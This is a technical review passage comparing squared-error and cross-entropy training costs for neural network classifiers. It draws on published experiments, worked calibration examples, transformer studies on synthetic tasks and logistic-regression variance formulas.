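|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.44 | 0.015 |
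| 0.01 | 3.95 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 18.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 25.96 | 0.865 |
| 0.6 | 28.72 | 0.957 |
| 1 | 30 | 1 |

The output always increases with the posterior, so the decisions still match the Bayes classifier's, but the outputs are not probabilities. For the posterior (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), dividing the outputs by 30 gives a sum of about 2.4. Applying softmax to the original outputs gives roughly (0.94, 0.06, 0.00004), which is far too confident. The formula of Saerens and colleagues, $p=z/(kM-(k-1)z)$, recovers the posterior exactly if training has reached the minimum.

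A network with a linear output layer can multiply all its outputs by $M$ by multiplying its last weights by $M$. Changing $M$ therefore doesn't change which decisions are best or which decisions the network can represent. It does change the path of training, because with the same initial weights and learning rate, training starts from a different position relative to the target. The constant $k$ changes the estimate itself, stretching the differences between small posteriors and compressing those between large ones. If $k$ is very large, every class with a non-zero posterior has a best output close to $M$, and the ranking almost disappears.

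### The number of classes

In *Exploring the role of loss functions in multiclass classification*, Demirkaya, Chen and Oymak (2020) tested whether squared error performs worse with many classes. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and trained the same type of network first on 25 randomly chosen classes and then on all 100. Their squared-error networks had linear outputs and no rescaling, and they tuned the initial learning rate by hand in each experiment.

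With 25 classes, both costs gave perfect accuracy on the training photographs, and cross-entropy gave higher accuracy on new ones. With 100 classes, cross-entropy still fitted the training set perfectly, but test accuracy with squared error stayed below 20%. An aggressive search over learning rates and schedules did not help. The full 100-class dataset also has four times as many photographs, but extra data would not normally lower accuracy so much.

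Demirkaya and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by giving the error on the correct class a modest weight of $\sqrt{K-1}$, which is about 10 for 100 classes ($k\approx10$ with $M=1$ in the notation above). Training accuracy rose above 90% and test accuracy to around 65%. With a much larger weight, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing and the network output 1 for every class, as we would expect from the formula for the best output.

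Their explanation is that squared error requires a particular value from every output, while cross-entropy requires only that the correct logit be well above the others. They prove a version of this for linear classifiers. If the inputs have $d$ dimensions and the $K$ classes are equally common, the average squared error cannot fall below $1-d/K$, compared with 1 for a classifier that always outputs zero. Cross-entropy can get arbitrarily close to zero if the classes are well enough separated.

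This bound applies to the cost, not to the classifier's decisions. Suppose 100 class centres are evenly spaced around a circle, so that $d=2$ and $K=100$. At each centre, the best linear classifier under squared error outputs 0.02 for the correct class and 0.01996 for each of its two neighbours. Its squared error is high, at 0.98, yet its largest output is correct at every centre. The bound also doesn't directly explain the collapse on CIFAR-100. That network had 36.5 million parameters to fit 5 million output values, so it did not lack capacity.

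Hui and colleagues later trained a related network, twice as wide, on all 100 classes with $k=1$ and $M=10$. It reached 76.5% accuracy with squared error and 76.7% with cross-entropy. Since $M$ affects only the path of training, the earlier collapse was probably an optimisation failure that a better scale can prevent. This is an inference, because the two studies also differ in network width and learning-rate schedule.

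The result on enwik8 is consistent with this. The dataset has 204 classes, but Hui and Belkin did not scale the squared error, and it was 0.8 points less accurate than cross-entropy. According to their table of settings, they also used a learning rate for squared error one tenth of that for cross-entropy. Either choice could explain the lower accuracy. On text8, which has 27 classes, they used the same network and equal learning rates, and squared error was 0.4 points more accurate.

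### The output layer

We can isolate the effect of the output layer by changing it while keeping the cost the same. Tyagi, Rane and colleagues (2024) did this for squared error in *Making Sigmoid-MSE Great Again*, but only with linear classifiers. They trained these with Output Reset, which stops squared error from penalising outputs that are beyond their targets. If the target is 1 and the output is 3, the method moves the target to 3. If the output for a wrong class is below 0, it lowers the target to match. It also shifts all the targets of an example by the same amount, because this doesn't change which output is largest.

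They compared linear outputs and sigmoid outputs, both with Output Reset, and a softmax classifier trained with cross-entropy. The table gives test error rates averaged over ten splits of the data.

| Dataset | Squared error, linear outputs | Squared error, sigmoid outputs | Cross-entropy, softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8.1% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 14.5% | 14.2% | 14.7% |
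| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 59.7% | 58.2% | 58.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 74.4% | 61.2% | 73.6% |
| Scrap | 31.1% | 38.1% | 31.3% |

The output layer made more difference than the cost function. Replacing linear outputs with sigmoids lowered the error rate by 13 points on SVHN and raised it by 7 points on Scrap. Squared error with linear outputs was within about one point of cross-entropy on all five datasets. Tyagi and colleagues suggest that squared error with sigmoids copes better with noisy data. That is plausible, since the cost of a single wrong label is bounded, but none of their experiments varies the amount of noise. Their classifiers had error rates near 60% on CIFAR-10, while modern networks have error rates below 5%.

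In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a deep network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet with nine costs or variants, eight times each. Softmax cross-entropy reached 77.0% accuracy, and squared error with linear outputs reached 77.2%. Cross-entropy with a separate sigmoid for each output reached 77.9%, even though softmax seems the natural choice when each photograph has only one correct label. Switching from softmax to sigmoid cross-entropy therefore changed accuracy more (0.9 points) than switching from softmax cross-entropy to squared error (0.2 points).

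We lack an experiment that trains a deep network with squared error both with and without softmax, tuning both versions equally carefully. Golik and colleagues kept the softmax in their speech recogniser, and squared error did much worse than cross-entropy when training began from random weights. Hui and Belkin removed the softmax, and squared error did slightly better than cross-entropy on most speech tasks. The two studies also used different networks, data and rescaling, so we can't attribute the whole reversal to softmax.

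### Tuning

Hui and Belkin argue that their comparison favoured cross-entropy, because earlier researchers had chosen the networks and nearly all the settings with that cost in mind. But squared error also had an advantage, since only its runs had $k$ and $M$ to adjust.

Kornblith and colleagues addressed this more directly by tuning each cost separately. They used about 50,000 held-out training photographs to choose the settings and the stopping point, then retrained on the full set. For squared error they chose $k=9$ and $M=60$, which worked better than Hui and Belkin's values. Squared error then scored 77.2% against 77.0%, as reported above, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its top-5 accuracy was slightly worse, at 92.8% against 93.4%.

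They then reused the ResNet-50 settings on Inception v3, a different network, and re-tuned only the stopping point. Squared error, which had been slightly ahead on ResNet-50, now reached 77.7%, 0.9 points behind softmax cross-entropy at 78.6%. Both the network and the quality of the tuning had changed, but the pattern suggests that the best values of $k$ and $M$, which softmax cross-entropy does not use, may differ between networks.

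*Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization* (2025), the most recent direct comparison, leaves the question open. It uses squared error, which makes it possible to calculate the best weights of a linear last layer directly instead of approaching them by gradient descent. The paper reports that this method is more accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 but less accurate on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes. It suggests that cross-entropy may do better on ImageNet because it has real advantages for classification, or because people have spent years refining the training practices that go with it.

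Networks trained with squared error and softmax cross-entropy were equally accurate on ImageNet, but the features learned with cross-entropy were more useful for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues froze each trained ResNet-50 and used its last hidden layer as input to a logistic regression on other image collections. On photographs of food, the squared error features gave 39.8% accuracy and the cross-entropy features 74.6%. On car models, the figures were 15.3% and 60.3%. Squared error had clustered the photographs of each ImageNet class tightly in the last hidden layer, which discards details that other tasks need. When they retrained all the weights on each new task, average accuracy was nearly the same, at 85.6% for squared error and 86.2% for cross-entropy. The results with frozen features are therefore a much stronger reason to prefer cross-entropy than ImageNet accuracy is, but only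 for someone who wants to reuse features without retraining them.

### Current practice and language models

Cross-entropy is still the usual choice in image classification. Liu, Ng and Gu (2026), in *A Layer Separation Optimization Framework for Cross-Entropy Training in Deep Learning*, describe training with softmax cross-entropy as a common task in image processing and pattern recognition. Their method breaks a deep network into shallow pieces that are easier to optimise. Earlier versions relied on squared error, and they derived a new bound to adapt the method to cross-entropy.

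A language model is a classifier with very many classes. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the label is the token that comes next. Pretraining, the main stage of training, repeats this over a large collection of text. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) says that pretraining generally maximises the log-likelihood of the next token, which is the same as minimising cross-entropy. Tsiolis and colleagues (2026) also call cross-entropy typical for pretraining. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) shows that nanoGPT, a compact public program for training language models, uses the cross-entropy function from the PyTorch software library.

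The usual justification for cross-entropy is maximum likelihood. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025), an introductory text, calls cross-entropy the statistically justified choice for this reason. The argument has special appeal for text, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The total cross-entropy is therefore minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole passage. The sum of squared errors has no such relation to that probability. This is a reason to find cross-entropy meaningful, but it doesn't show that squared error would produce a less accurate model.

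The argument from training speed is more practical. With softmax outputs, the early plateau under squared error gets longer as the number of classes grows. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the initial slope at the correct logit would be about −0.00002 under half the squared error, compared with almost −1 under cross-entropy. Linear outputs avoid this plateau but do not give probabilities from which to sample text. This approach would probably also need rescaling, and the comparisons with linear outputs above cover at most 1,000 classes.

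The closest direct evidence on accuracy comes from the two character-prediction tasks in the 2020 comparison, where a transformer did slightly better with squared error than with cross-entropy on 27 classes and slightly worse on 204. Those vocabularies are tiny by current standards, so the case for cross-entropy in pretraining rests more on its interpretation, its speed with many classes and long experience with it than on direct comparisons of accuracy.

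Theories based on squared error don't fill this gap. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) analyses how a transformer's error falls with more data and computation, using squared error because the mathematics is easier. According to the paper, even the predicted rates of improvement may not hold at cross-entropies of about 1.5 to 2, which are typical of language model training. Its experiments test only the qualitative predictions.

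Squared error can in principle be used to train language models, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) lists the Brier score as an alternative training objective. As an evaluation measure, the Brier score largely agrees with cross-entropy. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) scored language models throughout training with both cross-entropy and a measure based on the Brier score, and found a correlation of −0.966. The correlation is negative because a high score is good on one measure and bad on the other. However, all of these models were trained with cross-entropy, so the result does not show how a model trained with squared error would perform.

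The measure in that paper had to work for models that can produce text but can't output its probability. The Brier score in its reward form is one minus the squared error, or $2q(y)-\sum_x q(x)^2$ when the outcome is $y$. We can estimate it by drawing two independent samples from the model. The estimate is the number of samples that equal $y$, minus one if the samples equal each other. Each sample equals $y$ with probability $q(y)$, and the two samples match with probability $\sum_x q(x)^2$, so the estimate's expected value is exactly the Brier score. Cross-entropy has no comparably simple estimate, because it requires the logarithm of a probability.

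The Brier score has a newer use in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model generates answers to problems and receives rewards for them. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) collects a model's answers to one problem into a probability distribution and applies the Brier score to it. The more usual aim is to maximise the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, which is the improper linear score again. Suppose three candidate answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being correct. Always giving the first answer succeeds 60% of the time, while sampling answers in the true proportions succeeds only 46% of the time, so the usual reward pushes the model towards a single answer. With the Brier score, the true proportions score higher, with an expected score of 0.46 against 0.20 for always giving the first answer. A model trained with the Brier score would be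 less accurate on single samples, but its most frequent answer would still be correct 60% of the time.

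## How close do trained outputs come to the true probabilities?

On small artificial problems with a known posterior, a well-trained network's outputs are typically within a few hundredths of the true probabilities. Published simulations disagree on whether squared error or cross-entropy gets closer. On real data nobody knows the posterior, and the usual tests check only whether outputs are right on average over groups of inputs.

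### Simulations with a known posterior

Researchers know the posterior exactly if they choose the distribution of each class themselves and draw the examples from it. Richard and Lippmann did this for two problems with a single input. In one, three classes had bell-shaped distributions that differed only in their means. In the other, two classes were each a mixture of two bell curves, interleaved so that the posterior of class 1 falls, rises and falls again as the input increases. The network had 24 hidden units and was trained once on each of 4,000 examples per class.

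The network's outputs followed the posterior closely where examples were plentiful, and less closely where they were scarce. Training lowers the average cost, and an error in a region that contains one example in a thousand hardly affects that average. In sparse regions, radial basis function networks, whose hidden units each respond to a limited range of inputs, gave outputs near zero whatever the posterior was, and polynomial networks behaved erratically. The fit also got worse when Richard and Lippmann used only 1,000 examples per class or four hidden units.

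Richard and Lippmann then trained the 24-unit network with squared error, per-output cross-entropy and softmax cross-entropy. All three came about equally close to the posterior. Per-output cross-entropy penalises errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than squared error does, but it was no more accurate there. Softmax cross-entropy did slightly better in one sparse region of the two-class problem. These results required careful tuning, because small changes in step size affected accuracy. Richard and Lippmann tried step sizes from 0.001 to 0.5 and settled on 0.01 for squared error and 0.005 for the other two costs. They compared plotted curves and did not calculate the gap from the posterior, so they could have missed small differences between the costs.

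Shoemaker, Carlin and colleagues (1991) calculated the gap between trained outputs and the true posterior probabilities in *Least-Squares Learning and Approximation of Posterior Probabilities on Classification Problems*, but only for squared error. Their easier problem had two inputs and three heavily overlapping classes, for which the Bayes classifier is right 77.9% of the time. The best networks with three to five hidden units came within 0.1 percentage points of that accuracy, and their root-mean-square gap was between 0.025 and 0.03. Some networks with two hidden units were just as accurate, but their gap was always above 0.045.

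The harder problem had six classes of radar signal. Shoemaker and colleagues estimated the class distributions from real measurements, treated these estimates as the true distributions, and drew new examples from them. The Bayes classifier is right 96.3% of the time on this problem. The table gives averages over 50 training sets of 600 examples each.

| Classifier | Correct decisions | Root-mean-square gap from the posterior |
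|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.1% | 0.180 |
| Nearest neighbour | 94.2% | 0.099 |
| Neural network, 13 hidden units | 95.5% | 0.052 |
| Kernel estimator | 95.9% | 0.039 |
| Quadratic | 95.9% | 0.037 |

The kernel and quadratic classifiers had an advantage here because both assume Gaussian curves, and Shoemaker and colleagues had built the true distributions from Gaussian curves.

In a separate set of runs, increasing the training set from 600 to 3,000 examples reduced the network's gap only from 0.055 to 0.050. The learning rule had a larger effect when Shoemaker and colleagues tried a cruder form of backpropagation, which moves each weight up or down by a fixed amount or leaves it alone. With 3,000 examples, this method was almost as accurate as the standard one (95.5% against 95.6%), but its gap was 0.063.

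### Why the simulations disagree about the costs

Kline and Berardi (2005) also used simulated data in *Revisiting squared-error and cross-entropy functions for training neural network classifiers*, but concluded that cross-entropy has "significant, practical advantages" for estimating posteriors. They acknowledged that earlier research had found no appreciable difference.

Their data were more complicated than Richard and Lippmann's. There were three groups, and the inputs were three correlated normal variables, two correlated yes-or-no variables, two skewed variables, and a count from 0 to 10. The groups overlapped heavily. Each normal variable, for example, had means of 10, 5.5 and 7.5 in the three groups and a standard deviation of 5 in each.

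This difference in difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. With one input, thousands of examples and 24 hidden units, a network can adjust its output in one region without changing it much elsewhere. Both costs are then lowest when the outputs match each class's share of the examples in that region, so they lead to nearly the same outputs. With eight inputs, the examples are too thinly spread for this, so the network has to use the same weights for very different inputs, and the cost determines how much each example influences those weights.

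A small calculation shows how large this effect can be. Take the one-weight model $q=\sigma(wx)$, with a true weight of 1 and two equally common inputs, $x=1$ and $x=4$. The posterior is 0.731 at the first input and 0.982 at the second. Writing $v=p(1-p)$, the standard large-sample formulas for the variance of the fitted weight with $n$ examples are

$$\text{cross-entropy:}\;\; \frac{1}{n\,\mathbb{E}[v x^2]}, \qquad \text{squared error:}\;\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[v^3x^2]}{n\,\big(\mathbb{E}[v^2x^2]\big)^2}.$$

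The variance is 1.9 times as large under squared error as under Kullback-Leibler divergence, so squared error needs 1.9 times as many examples for the same precision. Squared error gives little weight to the examples at $x=4$, where $v$ is only 0.018. If all examples had the same input, the two variances would be equal.

This advantage of cross-entropy depends on correct labels and a model that can represent the posterior. A flexible network with little data may behave differently. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* states that cross-entropy tends to overfit more easily than squared error, though it relies partly on a personal communication from Lippmann. *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) states that cross-entropy estimates the posterior more precisely on average, but that the global minima of both costs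 are equally good. If so, any advantage must come from limited data or incomplete training.

### What calibration tests measure

Real data comes with labels but not the true posteriors. Richard and Lippmann suggest checking that the outputs for each input sum to one and that the average output for each class equals that class's share of the data. But a model that ignores its input and always outputs the class shares passes both checks.

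A stricter requirement is that the classifier be calibrated, meaning that among all inputs with the same output, the class occurs with a frequency equal to that output. If a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the patients it gives a 0.7 probability of illness are ill.

Exact repeats of an output are rare, so researchers sort the test examples into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted class. Hui and colleagues use the standard measure, known as expected calibration error,

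$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_k-\text{mean confidence}_k\,\big| ,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples in bin $k$. Suppose 600 of 1,000 photographs have a mean confidence of 0.95 and the classifier gets 90% of them right, while the other 400 have a mean confidence of 0.65 and it gets 50% right. The binned error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09, and since confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, the classifier is overconfident.

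A binned error of zero does not mean that the individual probabilities are right. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.7 for 100 patients, but the true probability of illness is 0.9 for half of them and 0.5 for the rest. The group as a whole has the right frequency, so the classifier is calibrated, yet every output is wrong by 0.2. In general, if $c(q)$ is the true frequency of the class among inputs with output $q$, then

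$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(q-c(q))^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(c(q)-p)^2\big].$$

The left-hand side is the mean squared difference between the output and the posterior, which is 0.04 in this example. Only the first term on the right measures miscalibration, and here it is zero. We can estimate that term from test labels by counting how often the class occurs at each output. The second term arises when the classifier gives the same output to patients with different posteriors, and binning the outputs cannot detect it.

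The binned error also depends on where the bin boundaries lie. Suppose we bin patients by their predicted probability of illness, and a classifier outputs 0.499 for 50 healthy patients and 0.501 for 50 ill ones. The binned error is 0.499 if a boundary lies at 0.5, but zero if all the patients are in one bin.

We can find out which of two networks is closer to the posterior, without bins, by comparing their squared errors on test labels. A network's expected squared error is the mean squared gap between its outputs and the posterior, plus the label variance. The label variance is the same for both networks, so the difference between their test errors estimates the difference between their mean squared gaps. Similarly, the difference between their test cross-entropies estimates the difference between their KL divergences. Neither measure gives the size of either network's gap.

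Labels can hide disagreement between annotators. If six of ten people label a photograph "cat" and four label it "dog", a dataset that keeps only the majority label records "cat". A network that outputs 1 for "cat" then matches the recorded label but not the distribution of the annotators' answers. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual correction methods all assume one-hot labels, and it adjusts a trained network's outputs towards that distribution instead.

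### From overconfidence to underconfidence

According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the accurate deep networks of the time were systematically overconfident. They found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Dividing by 2, for example, changes the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.52, 0.28, 0.20). The largest output stays the largest, so the decisions and the error rate don't change.

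That result no longer describes the best image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models were consistently underconfident on data like their training data, and better calibrated than earlier models on data from a different distribution. Corrections such as temperature scaling helped considerably on data like the training data, but they helped less as the data became less similar to it, and in extreme cases they made calibration worse.

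Models that answer in words can also state their confidence in words, and this stated confidence need not match their output probabilities. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) tested stated confidence in models that take both images and text. Most of the models were overconfident, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on all the tasks. Newer models have since replaced these. The results also do not show how close the models' output probabilities are to the posterior.

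### When does a low cost lead to calibration?

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, explain why a network can be well calibrated even when its outputs are far from the posterior probabilities. They start from the fact that, under any strictly proper cost, a classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment that depends only on its output lowers its expected cost. For example, if 60% of the patients with an output of 0.7 are ill, changing every 0.7 to 0.6 lowers the cost, whereas if 70% are ill, 0.7 is already the best single number for the group.

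A network can't make arbitrary adjustments, so they also prove a version for gentle ones. Let $\eta(q)$ be an adjustment between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than $q$ does. Their measure of miscalibration, the smooth calibration error $s$, is the largest possible value of $\mathbb{E}[(t-q)\,\eta(q)]$. Adding $\eta(q)$ to the output lowers the expected squared error by

$$2\,\mathbb{E}[(t-q)\,\eta(q)]-\mathbb{E}[\eta(q)^2],$$

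which is at most $2s$. If we take the $\eta$ that attains $s$ and add only $s\,\eta(q)$, the reduction is at least $2s^2-s^2=s^2$. (Clipping the result to between 0 and 1 can only lower the squared error further.) So if no gentle adjustment lowers the squared error by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, with the adjustments made to the logits.

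A deep network can make such adjustments itself with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues therefore argue heuristically that a well-trained network should already have made them. Their argument applies to the expected cost, which the test cost estimates, whereas training lowers the training cost. The older image classifiers fitted small datasets perfectly, so their training cost could be very low when their test cost was not. Newer models train on so much data that the two costs are nearly the same, which would explain why they are better calibrated.

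Logistic regression cannot adjust its outputs in this way. In an example by Błasiok and colleagues, two classes are equally common, with the inputs of class 0 spread evenly between −3 and 1 and those of class 1 between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is 0 for inputs below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. The sigmoid that minimises cross-entropy has a weight of about 1.45, so its outputs range from 0.19 to 0.81 over the inputs where the true probability is one half. At an input of 0.5, for example, it outputs 0.67.

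A model that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on these data, but its mean squared difference from the true posterior probabilities is 0.125. The badly calibrated logistic model is much closer, at 0.022, so calibration alone is a poor way to choose between models.

### Comparing the two costs in deep networks

The 2023 squentropy paper by Hui and colleagues has the broadest comparison of calibration under the two cost functions. It reports binned calibration errors for 32 results in language, speech and vision. Cross-entropy has the lower error in 26 and squared error in six, and some of the differences are very large.

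| Task | Accuracy, squared error | Binned error, squared error | Binned error, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.7% | 75.0% | 1.6% |
| BERT on SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.0% | 19.8% | 6.7% |
| Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 | 76.5% | 12.7% | 17.9% |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 76.2% | 8.2% | 6.7% |

However, most of the largest errors probably come from how Hui and colleagues converted the outputs to probabilities. They trained the squared-error networks with linear outputs, then applied softmax to measure confidence. With ten digits, a perfect squared-error network outputs 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. Softmax turns that 1 into $e/(e+9)=0.23$. At 97.7% accuracy, this implies a binned error of about 74.5%, close to the reported 75.0%. For the two classes of SST-2, softmax turns a 1 into 0.73. This implies an error of about 21%, and the reported error was 19.8%.

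On CIFAR-100, the target for the correct class was 10 instead of 1, so that softmax could give probabilities close to 1, and squared error had a lower binned error than cross-entropy. Softmax is still the wrong conversion, because the best outputs are 10 times the posterior and should just be divided by 10. The table therefore shows that applying softmax to outputs trained with squared error is a bad idea, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy gets closer to the posterior.

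*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) argues that squared error is the natural choice for calibration because the output that minimizes it is the probability, whereas the output that minimizes cross-entropy is the log-odds. This argument is weak because a sigmoid converts log-odds to a probability exactly.

The hybrid squentropy had the lowest binned error in 26 of the 32 results, even though its minimum is not at the true probabilities. Its squared term pulls the logits towards zero. With two classes and a true probability of 0.9, its average cost is lowest at an output of only 0.725. Hui and colleagues attribute its good calibration to this lower confidence, which offsets the overconfidence of their networks. With unlimited data and a fully flexible network, there would be no overconfidence to offset, and squentropy would be underconfident.

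### Transformers on tasks with a known answer

Researchers have recently returned to artificial data to test transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They generate each sequence from a random rule and compute the best possible prediction of the next item given the items so far, which is the posterior for the task. They then measure how far the network's output is from this posterior.

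Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained transformers with about 2.7 million parameters using cross-entropy. In one task, a hidden rule matches each of 20 symbols with a different partner. After the network has seen some of the pairs, the correct prediction for a new symbol gives equal probability to each remaining partner. The KL divergence between the network's predictions and the correct ones averaged 0.00082 nats for new symbols (nats are the units when KL divergence uses natural logarithms, and one bit is 0.693 nats). The divergence averaged 0.00011 nats in another task, where the network tracked a process with five hidden states. A smaller transformer that predicted a continuous quantity, divided into 41 bins, had a divergence of 0.034 nats.

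The smallest figures are best read as orders of magnitude. For the hidden-state task, Agarwal and colleagues report a mean KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions) of 0.018. These figures are inconsistent, because by Pinsker's inequality the average distance can be at most 0.0074 at that KL divergence. If the distance is right, the KL divergence is at least 0.00065 nats, about six times the reported value but still very small.

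The type of network made a large difference to accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues measured the error in the entropy of four networks' predictions on the hidden-state task. This is a weaker test than KL divergence, because the predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy. The average error was 0.024 bits for Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network, and 0.049 bits for a transformer. It was about 0.4 bits for an LSTM, an older recurrent network, and for a plain network with hidden layers. All four were trained with cross-entropy, so a suitable cost function did not guarantee accurate probabilities.

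In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) varied the size of a transformer and the amount of training. In their most revealing task, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden coordinates. The code changes from one sequence to the next, so the transformer has to work out from each sequence which symbols belong together. The table gives the mean KL divergence from the best possible prediction to the transformer's after 1,024 symbols.

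| Layers | Training sequences | Gap, bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 million | 0.105 |
| 2 | 25.6 million | 0.091 |
| 8 | 12.8 million | 0.0057 |
| 8 | 25.6 million | 0.0024 |

Four times as much training barely helped the two-layer network, which suggests that its size was the main limit. Doubling the training of the eight-layer network more than halved the gap, though part of the improvement may be due to the learning rate, which was also falling during that time. A gap of 0.0024 bits means the absolute errors in the 16 predicted probabilities add up to at most about 0.06 on average.

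The same eight-layer networks were about ten times further from the best prediction after 256 symbols, with a gap of 0.022 to 0.025 bits. Feder and Urbanke suggest that this stage is the hardest because the evidence narrows down the possible codes but is not yet enough to identify the right one. In a different task, where 64 symbols shared an unknown pattern of frequencies, eight-layer networks stayed within 0.007 bits of the best prediction at all the sequence lengths tested.

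These conditions are much more favourable than those of ordinary training. Each training step used newly generated sequences, so the networks could not overfit to repeated examples. The largest network had 26 million parameters and the largest vocabulary had 64 symbols. Neither study used squared error for training, so they don't show which cost function brings outputs closer to the true probabilities. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer also came very close to the exact Bayesian answer in mean squared distance, but its task was to estimate numerical quantities, not to classify.

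A network this close to the best prediction on its training distribution can still be far from the true probabilities elsewhere. Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on sequences of 64 symbols with a fixed code, then secretly shuffled the code for the test. After 1,024 symbols, the best predictor for the training distribution was 2.30 bits per symbol away from the true probabilities, and the transformer was 2.31 bits away. Longer sequences would hardly have helped, since a predictor that relies on the old code stays about 2.24 bits away even on an endless sequence.

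## In logistic regression, do more data and longer training lead to the optimal parameters?

With more data, the weights of logistic regression get closer to the optimal ones under either cost, as long as the model can represent the true posterior and the number of weights stays fixed. Longer training helps only up to a point. If the training data are linearly separable, the weights grow without limit under cross-entropy, and stopping early gives better probabilities than training to convergence.

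Logistic regression gives class 1 the probability $q=\sigma(w\cdot x)$, where $w\cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the inputs. In the well-specified case, the posterior is $p=\sigma(w^*\cdot x)$ for some weights $w^*$. Unless one input is a weighted sum of the others, these Bayes-optimal parameters are unique, so we can compare the trained weights with them directly.

### Many examples per weight

With unlimited data, the population risk has its minimum at $w^*$ under both costs. It also falls all the way along the straight line from any other weights to $w^*$. The slopes along that line, pointing away from $w^*$, are

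$$\text{cross-entropy:}\;\;\mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)\,(w-w^*)\cdot x\big], \qquad \text{half the squared error:}\;\;\mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)\,q(1-q)\,(w-w^*)\cdot x\big].$$

The sigmoid is increasing, so $q-p$ has the same sign as $(w-w^*)\cdot x$, and both slopes are positive. A well-specified model with unlimited data therefore has no bad local minima under squared error, even though that cost is not convex. Such minima can appear when the sample is small or the model is misspecified, as in the earlier examples.

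With $n$ examples, the minimum of the training cost lies near $w^*$ but not exactly at it. To find how near, we expand the slope of the training cost around $w^*$. The fitted weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$\hat w-w^*\approx -H^{-1}g,$$

where $g$ is the average slope at $w^*$ and $H$ the average curvature there. The slope for one example is $(p-t)\,x$ under cross-entropy. Its mean is zero and its covariance is $\mathbb{E}[v\,xx^\top]$, where $v=p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label. The curvature is the same matrix, so one copy cancels. Half the squared error has an extra factor $v$ in the slope, which gives two different matrices, $A=\mathbb{E}[v^2xx^\top]$ for the curvature and $B=\mathbb{E}[v^3xx^\top]$ for the covariance. The large-sample covariance of the fitted weights is therefore

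$$\text{cross-entropy:}\;\;\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}[v\,xx^\top]^{-1}, \qquad \text{squared error:}\;\;\frac1n\,A^{-1}BA^{-1}.$$

The earlier example had one weight, with $w^*=1$, and inputs of 1 and 4 that were equally common. In that example, squared error needed 1.9 times as many examples as cross-entropy. The formulas also give the precision under each cost, with $v=0.1966$ at input 1 and $v=0.0177$ at input 4.

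| | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the fitted weight | 4.17/n | 8.07/n |
| Standard deviation with 1,000 examples | 0.065 | 0.090 |
| Mean excess KL divergence | 0.50/n | 0.97/n |
| Mean calibration error | 0.091/n | 0.176/n |

Cross-entropy even gives the lower calibration error, which is the distance that squared error itself minimises.

Cross-entropy is never worse in this setting. For one weight, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives $(\mathbb{E}[v^2x^2])^2\le\mathbb{E}[vx^2]\,\mathbb{E}[v^3x^2]$, so the variance under squared error is at least as large as under cross-entropy. The variances are equal only if $v$ is the same at every non-zero input. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) says it is well known that likelihood costs are optimal for estimating such parameters. The University of Edinburgh's *softmax regression*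 notes state that least squares finds the right parameters with infinite data, but that maximum likelihood finds them faster if the model is well-specified.

With $d$ weights and $n$ training examples, the mean excess risk under cross-entropy is about $d/(2n)$, whatever the distribution of the inputs. For example, with 10 weights and 10,000 examples, the mean excess KL divergence is about 0.0005.

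According to Hui and Belkin, a 2015 paper by Sangari and Sethares found that squared error with softmax can reach the same variance of the estimated parameters as cross-entropy in half as many gradient descent iterations. This result concerns computation, not data, so it doesn't contradict the formulas above. The two variances can be almost equal, because $v$ is close to 0.25 everywhere if the true weights are small. The number of iterations depends on the step size and on how much the cost function's curvature varies with direction, and either cost function can have the more even curvature.

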